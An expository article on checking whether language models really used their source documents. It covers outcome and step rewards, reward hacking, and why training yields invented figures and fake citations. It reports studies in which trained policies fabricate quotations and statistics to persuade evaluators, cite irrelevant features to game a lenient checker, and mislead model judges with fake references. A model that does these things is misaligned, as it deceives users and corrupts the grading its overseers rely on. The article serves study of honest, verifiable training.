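# Checking whether a language model used its source: rewards for verifiable steps and the problem of invented specifics

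## What does it mean for a model to have used its source?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People often ask it to work from a document. A user uploads an annual report, or a search program retrieves a few passages, and the user expects the model's answer to rest on that material. The document, passages, table or image that the model works from is its source. The model also retains a good deal from its training and can state it without reading the source. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or, in plainer terms, memory. An answer that looks as if it came from the source may therefore have come from memory, or the model may have made up a plausible figure that appears nowhere. Specifics (numbers, dates, names, quotations, references) do most to make an answer look well sourced. An invented specific is one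 that the model states as fact but that neither the source nor any real reference supports.

One remedy is for developers to reward checkable steps during training as well as the final answer. These steps include naming the right passage, quoting it exactly, and setting out a calculation that a program can repeat. Whether such rewards make a model work from its source depends on what "using a source" means, and even a very small example shows that the phrase has several meanings.

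Suppose a table on page 61 of a company's annual report gives revenue of $412 million for 2024 and $457 million for 2025. A user asks for the growth rate and the evidence for it. A good answer cites the page, copies the two figures and shows the calculation. Revenue rose by $45 million, and 45/412 is about 10.9%.

### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains this with a thermostat that measures the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices earned more points. The policy is the rule for choosing an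 action based on the temperature, and training shifts it toward choices that scored well.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Lambert notes that trainers usually treat a whole response as a single choice and give it one score. They start from a model that already writes well, and they commonly subtract a penalty when training moves the model far from that starting point.

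Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe one widely known version of the procedure. For each question their system drew 16 outputs from the current policy, scored them, and compared each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the growth question went through this procedure, and 4 of the 16 answers gave 10.9% and received a reward of 1 while the other 12 received 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The calculation doesn't take into account how an answer was produced, so a lucky guess among the four right answers gets the same advantage as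 an answer worked out from page 61.

An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. An intermediate reward is a score for a step along the way, such as a quotation or a calculation. The checker is the program, model or person that decides whether an output or a step earns its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the checker compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, where many different answers could be right, the checker can run a suite of tests instead.

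Outcome rewards of this kind can be very effective. Guo and colleagues scored a model's mathematics answers for correctness and layout but did not score its reasoning, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome rewards with rewards for individual steps, outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit as long as the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards do, but they usually come from a second model trained to judge each step, and that model can be biased or exploited.

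Such exploitation is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure. A developer who rewards page references to encourage careful reading may instead get a model that attaches a page number to every sentence. Guo and colleagues kept learned judges out of their reasoning tasks because they had observed that such judges become vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Checkable steps therefore look attractive, since a simple program can score at least some of them without a learned judge.

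### Existence, support and use

A model has used its source for a claim only if the cited source is real (existence), the source backs the claim (support), and the model's claim depended on the source (use).

The distinction comes from work on citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, used these conditions to evaluate an AI agent that analyses companies' sustainability reports, and labelled them existence, support and causality. Both definitions test existence at the level of whole documents, which is too coarse for an annual report that may run to a hundred pages or more. Here the test has to cover the specific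 page and figure.

Existence is the easiest to establish, because a program can search page 61 for "457". Support requires a judgement about meaning. The figure must come from the right row and year and be in the right units, and the conclusion must follow from it. A person can judge this, and a model trained to decide whether one text implies another can do so less reliably. Wallat and colleagues point out that most earlier research on citations measured support and neglected the causal condition.

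Use is harder to check because the answer does not contain the evidence for it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) observes that whether a document supports an output does not depend on which model produced the output. If two models return the same answer to the growth question, word for word, one after reading page 61 and the other from memory, any check that compares the answer with the annual report must give both the same score, however thorough it is.

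Evidence of use therefore has to come from rerunning the model under changed conditions. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that tests whether removing a retrieved document changes the answer or the citations. It scores this separately from whether the answer is correct and the citations match. In a finer test, counterfactual substitution, an experimenter changes a fact in the source and asks the question again. If the 2025 figure is changed from 457 to 441, a model that works from the page should divide 29 by 412 and answer about 7.0%. A model that still answers 10.9% probably did not get its answer from the edited figure.

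An unchanged answer is only probable evidence that the model did not use the cited information. Wallat and colleagues propose, as a necessary condition, that a statement should change when the cited information changes, unless the model reached it through other evidence or memory. An annual report, for example, often repeats its revenue in the chairman's letter. If the experimenter edits only the table, a model that checks the figure against the letter may have good reason to keep its old answer. A change to 7.0% is less ambiguous, because neither memory nor the letter would have supplied that figure.

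### Four faulty answers to one question

The three properties can fail separately, and different checks catch the failures. In the table below, the annual report also has a row for cost of sales ($268 million in 2024 and $301 million in 2025) on the same page as revenue.

| The model's answer | Existence | Support | Use | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose from $398 million to $457 million (page 64), or 14.8%. The figure 398 appears nowhere. | Fails | Fails | Fails for the invented figure | Search the page for the figure |
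| Revenue rose from $268 million to $301 million (page 61), or 12.3%. | Holds | Fails: these are costs | Holds | Compare the row label with the claim |
| Revenue rose from $412 million to $457 million (page 61); 45/412 is 11.9%. | Holds | Holds for the figures, fails for the rate | Holds | Repeat the division |
| Revenue rose from $412 million to $457 million (page 61), or 10.9%. The model recalled the rate and then added the citation. | Holds | Holds | Fails | Change the figure in the source and ask again |

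Wallat and colleagues describe references to documents that do not exist as relatively easy to spot, and the same goes for the invented $398 million, provided the checker looks for the figure itself. Page 64 is a real page. A checker that only confirms that the page number falls within the annual report will accept the answer, and the page number will make the answer look more careful than it would without one. (Why a model produces such a figure at all, when it could admit that it has not found one, is a matter of how training scores guesses.)

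The answer that mistakes costs for revenue passes a search for its figures, since both numbers appear in the source exactly where the answer says they do. The model did depend on its source here, because editing the cost row will change the answer. *ContextCite* (2024), which presents a method for tracing an output back to parts of its source, uses this kind of error to distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for passages that support a statement, and it may find none for a misread fact. Contributive attribution looks for passages that caused the statement, so it would identify the row that the model misread. A test of use helps diagnose such an answer, but passing the test is not evidence that the answer is right.

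With the faulty division, the score depends on which claims the checker examines. The answer states two revenue figures and a rate. A checker that verifies only quotations finds both revenue figures correct and gives the answer full marks, even though the rate, which was the only number requested, is wrong.

The remaining case is the recalled answer, which Wallat and colleagues would call post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers without the source and then attaches a passage that fits. The rate is right, and page 61 confirms it, only because the model's memory happened to agree with the source. Companies sometimes restate earlier results. Suppose the annual report restated 2024 revenue as $405 million, while the model had learned the original $412 million from press coverage. Growth measured from the restated figure is 52/405, about 12.8%, but a model that answers from memory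 will still give 10.9%. A user who had checked a dozen of its earlier answers against the page and found them all correct would have had no warning of this error.

### The case for rewarding checkable steps

The growth question has one short answer, and a developer who has the right figure can score it immediately. A ten-page analysis of the same annual report may contain a hundred claims, and someone has to find and judge the evidence for each. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check. His example of the second kind is an essay, where checking every statement can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets the marker check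 code without reading it.

For a long answer, a developer can reward the parts that a program can check quickly instead of judging the whole. The developer records in advance that the revenue figures are 412 and 457 and that they appear on page 61. A program can then check the page reference and the quotations, and repeat the division, for thousands of outputs at once. The developer hopes that these steps are also hard to produce without reading the source, so that a model has to learn to read it to earn the reward regularly.

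Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task depends on how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. He supports the law with examples and a general argument, not with an experiment. Checking quotations meets four of the conditions fairly easily. The requirement that the check track quality closely is harder to meet, because an exact quotation is a sign of a good answer only so far as it bears on the claim.

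Steps also vary greatly in how hard they are to produce without reading the source. A model is unlikely to guess a full sentence from an unpublished document. A page number in an annual report is easier to guess because these reports resemble one another, and the model may have already memorized the revenue of a well-known company.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for the general argument in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained small models to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The programs are simple enough for a computer to check all 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features decided each case. Their true score for an explanation combined precision (the share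 of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of features in a complete reason that the model cited).

An outcome reward, based only on whether the explanation gave the right decision, did not separate good explanations from bad ones. Over pairs of explanations of different quality, it favoured the worse one with a probability of 0.504, which is about chance. In training, nearly every output soon gave the right decision and earned the full reward, so the reward differences within each group vanished and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. Rewarding the exact score for the cited features raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

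A slightly lenient intermediate reward did worse than the outcome reward. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against a checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy drifted toward citing more features, in one case eight when three decided the case. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Some loss recurred in all ten replication runs, though its size varied. These are small models on one narrow task, and the true score measures support, meaning whether the cited features really decided the case. It doesn't test whether the model's answer depended on them. Still, the experiment illustrates both parts of the argument, and rewarding steps helped when the reward also penalized irrelevant citations.

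Let c be the reward a model loses by reading, either through deductions for length or because the harder route fails more often. Let P be the penalty for an answer produced without reading, if the checker catches it, and q the probability that it does. If the two kinds of answer otherwise earn the same reward, reading scores higher on average when qP is greater than c. With P at 1 and c at 0.1, the checker must catch more than one such answer in ten. A larger penalty can make up for a low q, as long as q is above zero. For the invented $398 million, searching the page for the figure brings q close to 1. For the 10.9% recalled from memory, q is zero under every check that compares the answer with an unaltered page 61, so no penalty will make reading score higher.

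## Why does training produce invented specifics?

Suppose a user asks for a company's 2025 revenue in Brazil, and the annual report breaks revenue down only by continent. The right answer is that the report doesn't include that figure. A model may instead answer $31 million and add a page number. Much of the scoring that developers use gives no credit for the honest answer, while the invented figure has some chance of being marked right.

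### Scores that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and leaving a blank scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. They state the general result that if a grader gives only ones and zeros, and always gives zero for an admission of ignorance, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

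The same scoring favours precise answers over vague ones. If a question asks for a date, "30 September" might match the answer key, but "sometime in autumn" can't. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

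This kind of scoring is very common. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. If two models differ only in that one says when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these tests. Developers use such tests to decide which model is better.

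Training rewards often work the same way. In the worked example of 16 answers to the growth question, if the model had answered that it could not find the figures, it would have scored 0, the same as for a wrong answer, and training would have made both responses less likely.

To explain why the model has a plausible figure to offer in the first place, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The result of this stage is called a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is post-training. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate when it writes statements will be at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen them cannot tell the true version from a false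 one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A small company's revenue in one country is a similar kind of fact.

The bound applies to base models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so it doesn't make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle move a model in that direction, but scoring that rewards guesses pushes it the other way.

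Giving the model a source helps only when the source has the answer and the model finds it. Kalai and colleagues note that their result about guessing applies equally to models that can search, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. The question about Brazil is an example of this.

Their proposed remedy is to put a penalty for mistakes into existing benchmarks and to state it in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the grader chooses. Answering then beats abstaining when

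p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which works out to p > t. With t at 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, and with t at 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula). Several national exams have used penalties of this sort.

The argument is theoretical. It shows which strategy scores best, but not how many of the invented specifics in current models come from the scoring and how many from other parts of training.

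### How much checking is enough?

A penalty for mistakes works only if the checker catches them, and the checker may look up only some of the specifics in a long analysis of an annual report.

Suppose an accepted specific earns 1, an honest "the report does not say" earns 0.3, and a detected invention costs 2. Let c now stand for the share of specifics that the checker looks up, and assume that looking one up always exposes an invention. An invention that nobody looks up passes as genuine and earns 1. On average, then,

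score for inventing = (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2) = 1 − 3c

Inventing a specific earns a higher average reward than honesty when 1 − 3c exceeds 0.3, so when c is below about 23%. If a developer looks up ten specifics in every hundred, c is 0.1 and each invention earns 0.7 on average, more than twice the reward for honesty. Training can push the model toward invention without the model calculating any of this, as long as it sometimes invents specifics to begin with.

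If an honest admission earns h and a detected invention costs L, the checker has to look up more than (1 − h)/(1 + L) of the specifics to make honesty the better choice. The threshold moves a good deal with the settings:

| Setting | Share the checker must look up |
|---|---|
| As above (honesty earns 0.3, a detected invention costs 2) | 23% |
| Honesty earns nothing | 33% |
| Honesty earns 0.6 | 13% |
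| A detected invention costs 5 | 12% |
| Looking up a specific exposes only half of the inventions | 47% |

The last row matters most in practice because many checks are weaker than they appear. A developer who confirms only that every cited page exists may believe that c is 100%, but c is zero for an invented figure attributed to a real page.

Raising the reward for honesty without adding any checks gives the model an incentive to give up. If "not stated in the report" earns 0.6 and a correct figure earns 1, a model that finds the correct figure in half its attempts, and earns nothing in the rest, averages 0.5. It does better by refusing every question without opening the report. To prevent this, the checker has to confirm that the report doesn't contain the answer, which is harder than confirming a quotation because it means searching the whole document instead of one page.

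### Evidence from fake citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied whether post-training pushes models toward invention, using references to court cases and research papers. References suit this question because a checker can look for them in public databases. Naboulsi pre-registered the study by filing the predictions and planned analysis before asking any model a question.

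The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Within each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones (most cited between 2 and 49 times), and a third had no correct reference. The main analysis covered twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of its training. Each of three model families supplied a base model and three post-trained versions. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 outputs. Naboulsi looked up the references in databases, then had a language model with web access examine those the databases had not confirmed.

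On the questions about obscure works, an estimated 4.8% of base models' outputs contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with 56.7% for the final versions. Part of this gap exists because base models rarely cite anything. In one family, 5.3% of the base model's outputs contained a reference, compared with 76.3% for the final version. The low fabrication rate is therefore weak evidence that base models are less prone to inventing references.

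Most of the rise in fabricated references came before any training stage that optimized a reward or a preference, which also complicates the argument about rewards. The odds of a fabricated reference were already about 10 times the base level after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They rose to about 17 times the base level after the next stage, which trains a model toward outputs that evaluators prefer, and stayed there. One reading is that imitation taught the models to write answers that contain references, and the later stages strengthened that habit.

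Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model is unlikely to remember it and so should be most likely to invent one. Instead, the rise was about the same on obscure works as on well-known ones, with an odds ratio between the two of 1.09 per stage and a confidence interval that included no difference. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly away from the predicted effect.

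The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. With three more checkpoints, fifteen in total, the difference was 41.5 points, although the added base model behaved like a post-trained one, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

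Naboulsi tested whether asking for citations leads to more fake references simply because it makes answers longer. A comparison prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated more often under the citation prompt, by 12.6 points in the registered analysis, which accepted every reference that the databases had confirmed. A hand check then found that only 12 of 20 such references were right, so Naboulsi had all 6,852 references at risk of this error examined again. With the corrections, the difference was 28.4 points.

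Length is therefore not the explanation, but obedience could be, since post-trained models follow instructions better than base models do. A model that obeys a request for two citations but can't recall two real ones will produce fakes, even if no reward taught it to. The number of references also matters, because the study counted an output as fabricated if it contained even one fake reference. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the main effect fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Under that prompt, only 31.9% of outputs contained any reference, compared with 67.7% under a neutral one. This fits the argument about incentives, at least in that models cite less when the instructions allow them to admit uncertainty.

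Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the references, such as how many there were and whether the author names looked plausible, and had no information about whether the references existed. Given pairs of outputs from a base model and its post-trained version, it scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time. When both outputs had the same number of references, this fell to about 52%, so the scores depended mostly on the number of references. A developer who rewarded answers for containing references, without checking them, would favour the models that fabricate more, but this result doesn't show that any developer did so.

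Naboulsi gave the models no document to work from, so every reference came from memory, and the results show only whether those references exist. Naboulsi alone labelled the sample used to validate the automated judge. The judge caught 78% of the fabrications in the larger of two hand checks, and partway through the project it became more likely to label references fake. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates. The study's most important limitation is that Naboulsi compared finished models and never varied the reward. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that this is unproven.

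### A policy and a reward model without the story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward to train models on a task that comes with a source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model then checks the first model's outputs during training.

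Wen and colleagues took their reading task from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. They trained the policy separately against two reward models. One was a general model trained on users' preferences between chatbot responses. The other was a task-specific model trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages.

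They then hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question, and they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The results were as follows:

| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved the output | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
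| Wrong answers approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% |

The policy's actual accuracy hardly improved. It had become better at persuading people and no better at answering.

It did so partly by inventing specifics. In one example, about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with apparent quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues identified as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. Training made the policy's inventions more convincing. The policy had also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

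Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, and evaluators' false approvals increased much less. They concluded that the imperfect reward had caused the problem. They said their main result emerged from "standard, innocuous practices", unlike the results of earlier studies in which researchers had set out to produce misleading models.

Three other researchers, who had planned to build on the experiment, later disputed that description. When they ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, they also saw the reward rise during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, and the published starting model, from before the reinforcement learning, already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

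The cause was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before passing it to the policy. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story.

An appendix table in the paper lists the task-specific reward model's input as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without a passage. The critics were therefore not quite right, as far as the reward models are concerned, that the paper mentions neither of these choices. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's input and doesn't mention a cut at 482 tokens, so a reader could hardly have worked out from it what the policy had seen.

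The critics then reran the experiment for the general reward model with the full story available to both models. They switched to a policy that could take in longer texts and had it reason before giving its answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% over the course of training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. The reward rose as well, so improving the score and improving the answers went together. (Their prompts also promised that a fact checker would mark quotations that matched the story.)

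This supports the critics' view that the missing story mattered a great deal. They also attributed the reward hacking in the original training run entirely to it, but their own control experiment makes that hard to maintain. They kept the new policy and the reasoning step but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no story. As they expected, accuracy ended up much lower than with the full text, but the pattern they were trying to explain, a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. Something about the original policy, or the lack of a reasoning step, must also have contributed, and they did not test which. If the code also shortened the stories in the run where Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the gain they saw there also suggests that the original policy had something to learn from.

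The critics did not repeat the original study's evaluation with human readers, so they did not measure whether people would approve fewer wrong answers from a policy trained with the full story. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model, though it had the same defect. They cited limited computing power, since each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. Wen and colleagues had found a similar rise in false approvals on a programming task. The critics found a milder problem in that task, because the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they did not claim that this explained most of the result. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

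In reply, the original team defended both choices as realistic. Popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, they wrote, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had deliberately kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier research on debates between models, they said, had limited its judges in a similar way. They described their system as a model organism, meaning a model built to show a failure so that researchers can study it. They maintained that the deception was unintended but accepted that people could disagree about where to draw that line.

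The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but a less convincing defence of the paper's claim about standard practice, because a model organism is close to what the paper had contrasted itself with. The comparison with hurried readers is also loose, because the study's evaluators had three minutes with the passage and could search it for a quotation, which the reward model could never do.

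Still, the experiment illustrates what happens when neither the policy nor the checker has the source. The reward can then depend only on how the argument reads. An exact quotation and an invented one in the same style will earn the same score, because the reward model can't check either against the story. In terms of the audit example, c is zero and an invention always earns the full 1. The task format made this worse by requiring the policy to choose A or B and argue for its choice. A policy that had seen a tenth of the story could not earn a reward by saying that the answer was not in its part.

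The critics' control experiment shows, however, that accuracy does not have to fall under these conditions. The checker cannot push the policy toward accurate quotation without the source, but whether the policy then gets worse seems to depend on the model and how it produces its answers.

The policy and the checker both needed the full story. Without it, the checker would have rewarded a real quotation no more than a fake one, even if the policy had the story. If only the checker had the full story, it could have penalized fake quotations, but the policy would have seen only the opening and had little chance of finding real ones. At best, the policy could have learned to abstain, if the task had allowed that.

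## Why do graders and readers accept invented specifics?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved most of the trained policy's wrong answers, even though they had the passage in front of them. Precise detail persuades people partly because, in human writing, it is usually a sign that the writer has checked the facts. For example, an analyst who gives a company's revenue to the nearest million has probably looked it up.

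### What a precise figure tells a reader

Research on estimates gives this habit some support. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people were unsure, answers with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. The precision of the answers also provided information that people's own confidence ratings did not.

Readers take precision as a sign of confidence and act on it. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes an experiment in which participants judged people who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "2,600 miles". In a second part, 163 people guessed the prices of household goods using suggestions from an audience, such as $60 or $63. When they chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise numbers. According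 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, these choices reflect perceived confidence, not true expertise.

According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, precision may suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted. In two experiments reported in *Context, precision and social perception*, the impression a precise number made depended heavily on the setting. Readers expect exact figures in an analysis of an annual report, though, so an invented one is unlikely to look out of place.

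A small calculation shows why the habit fails with language models. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a company's revenue in Brazil and thinks it equally likely that the analyst has or has not found it. An analyst who has found the figure states it exactly 90% of the time. One who hasn't makes up an exact figure only 10% of the time, because inventing a convincing number takes some thought and a colleague may discover it. If the manager receives an exact figure, the probability that the analyst found it is

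(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A language model can write "$31 million" as easily as "a small share of sales". If it gives an exact figure 90% of the time whether or not it has found one, the same calculation gives 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. That is the manager's starting estimate, so the figure gives the manager no reason to change it. Real models will fall somewhere between these two cases, and training that rewards guesses moves them toward the second.

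### Fake references and model judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because this costs far less than hiring people. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested such judges. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it showed that fabricated citations could disrupt the judges' accuracy. Ye and colleagues then automated the test. A language model invents a plausible book reference, with an author and page number, and adds it to the worse of two answers. The judge compares the two answers before and after the reference is added. Its verdict should stay the same, because the reference doesn't improve the answer.

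Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much such additions reduced accuracy. They gave five models multiple-choice questions with ten options each and attached statements of authority to incorrect options. Average accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in mathematics (from 61% to 47%), 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. The effect varied widely by model and subject. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 51% to 20% in chemistry, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 94% to 91% in mathematics but from 69% to 52% in history.

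Wang and colleagues suggest that models defer to authority when they are unsure of the facts. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation, but GPT-4o held steady in history despite starting at a similar level. If this explanation is right, it is a problem for grading, because developers most need a judge's help with claims that have no answer key.

The same additions did little harm to average accuracy on four sets of paired answers that people had already ranked. It rose by 8 points on one set and 2 on another, and fell by 1 on each of the other two. Wang and colleagues guess that a cited expert sometimes prompts the judge to check more carefully.

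In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges and found a large effect on factual questions. They took 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and had a language model add fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair. They then counted how often each judge chose the right answer, where guessing would give 50%. In another test from the same question set, the wrong answers used confident wording and the right ones sounded unsure.

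| Judge | Confident wording | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning to the judge | Fake citations, after the judge reviewed its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Yin and colleagues did not report results for the same pairs without the fake citations, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown, but the first column gives a rough idea. All three judges nearly always picked the right answer when the wrong one merely sounded confident, which suggests that they knew most of the facts. With fake citations on the wrong answers, Gemma did no better than chance.

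Warning the judge about this specific bias in the prompt helped more than asking it to review its verdict afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 pairs wrong; the warning corrected 62 of them and the review corrected 28. In its reviews, the judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Even with the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the falsely documented answer in nearly one in ten pairs.

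Labels attached to a response can have a similar effect to references. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured responses labelled as coming from an expert over those labelled as coming from a person, and responses labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled as dating from 1950.

A judge that reacts to a reference might be checking it, for instance by recalling whether the paper exists. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined this with four open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) and 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions. They damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years made every judge less likely to prefer that answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Shuffling the web addresses so that titles no longer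 matched their links reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two judges.

These judges could spot a scrambled title by reading it, but could not open a link to check where it led. The results for dates are harder to explain, because the judges penalized incorrect past years more than future years, which are obviously impossible. Memory of the real publication dates might contribute, but it would not explain why the judges penalized impossible dates less. Hou and colleagues leave open how much validity affects the judges' decisions, if at all.

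Making models suspicious of citations would not solve the problem either. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. The models were responding to claims rather than grading answers, but the results bear on how citations affect their judgement. Adding a fabricated citation to a false claim lowered three models' error rates by about 7 to 14 points, as if it had made them suspicious, but raised three others' by up to 4.6 points.

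On true claims, fabricated citations increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points, and real citations increased errors in six of the seven. The models often responded to the presence of a citation rather than to whether the cited work existed.

### What citations do to readers' trust

People seldom open cited links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and for others they were pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

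People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The effect was small, since the reported statistics imply that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. This analysis also appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

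Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. That figure overstates how often they checked, because Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, as a check. About 42% of the people who saw citations did this at least once. Participants were paid two dollars and took a median of 17 minutes to finish the whole task, so few had much reason to investigate.

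Participants reported less trust when citations were random than when they were relevant. The reason is unclear, because participants looked at the addresses for so few answers. Either those few answers lowered the average substantially, or the two groups of participants differed in some other way. People who checked also reported less trust, but the experiment cannot show whether their doubt came before checking or resulted from it.

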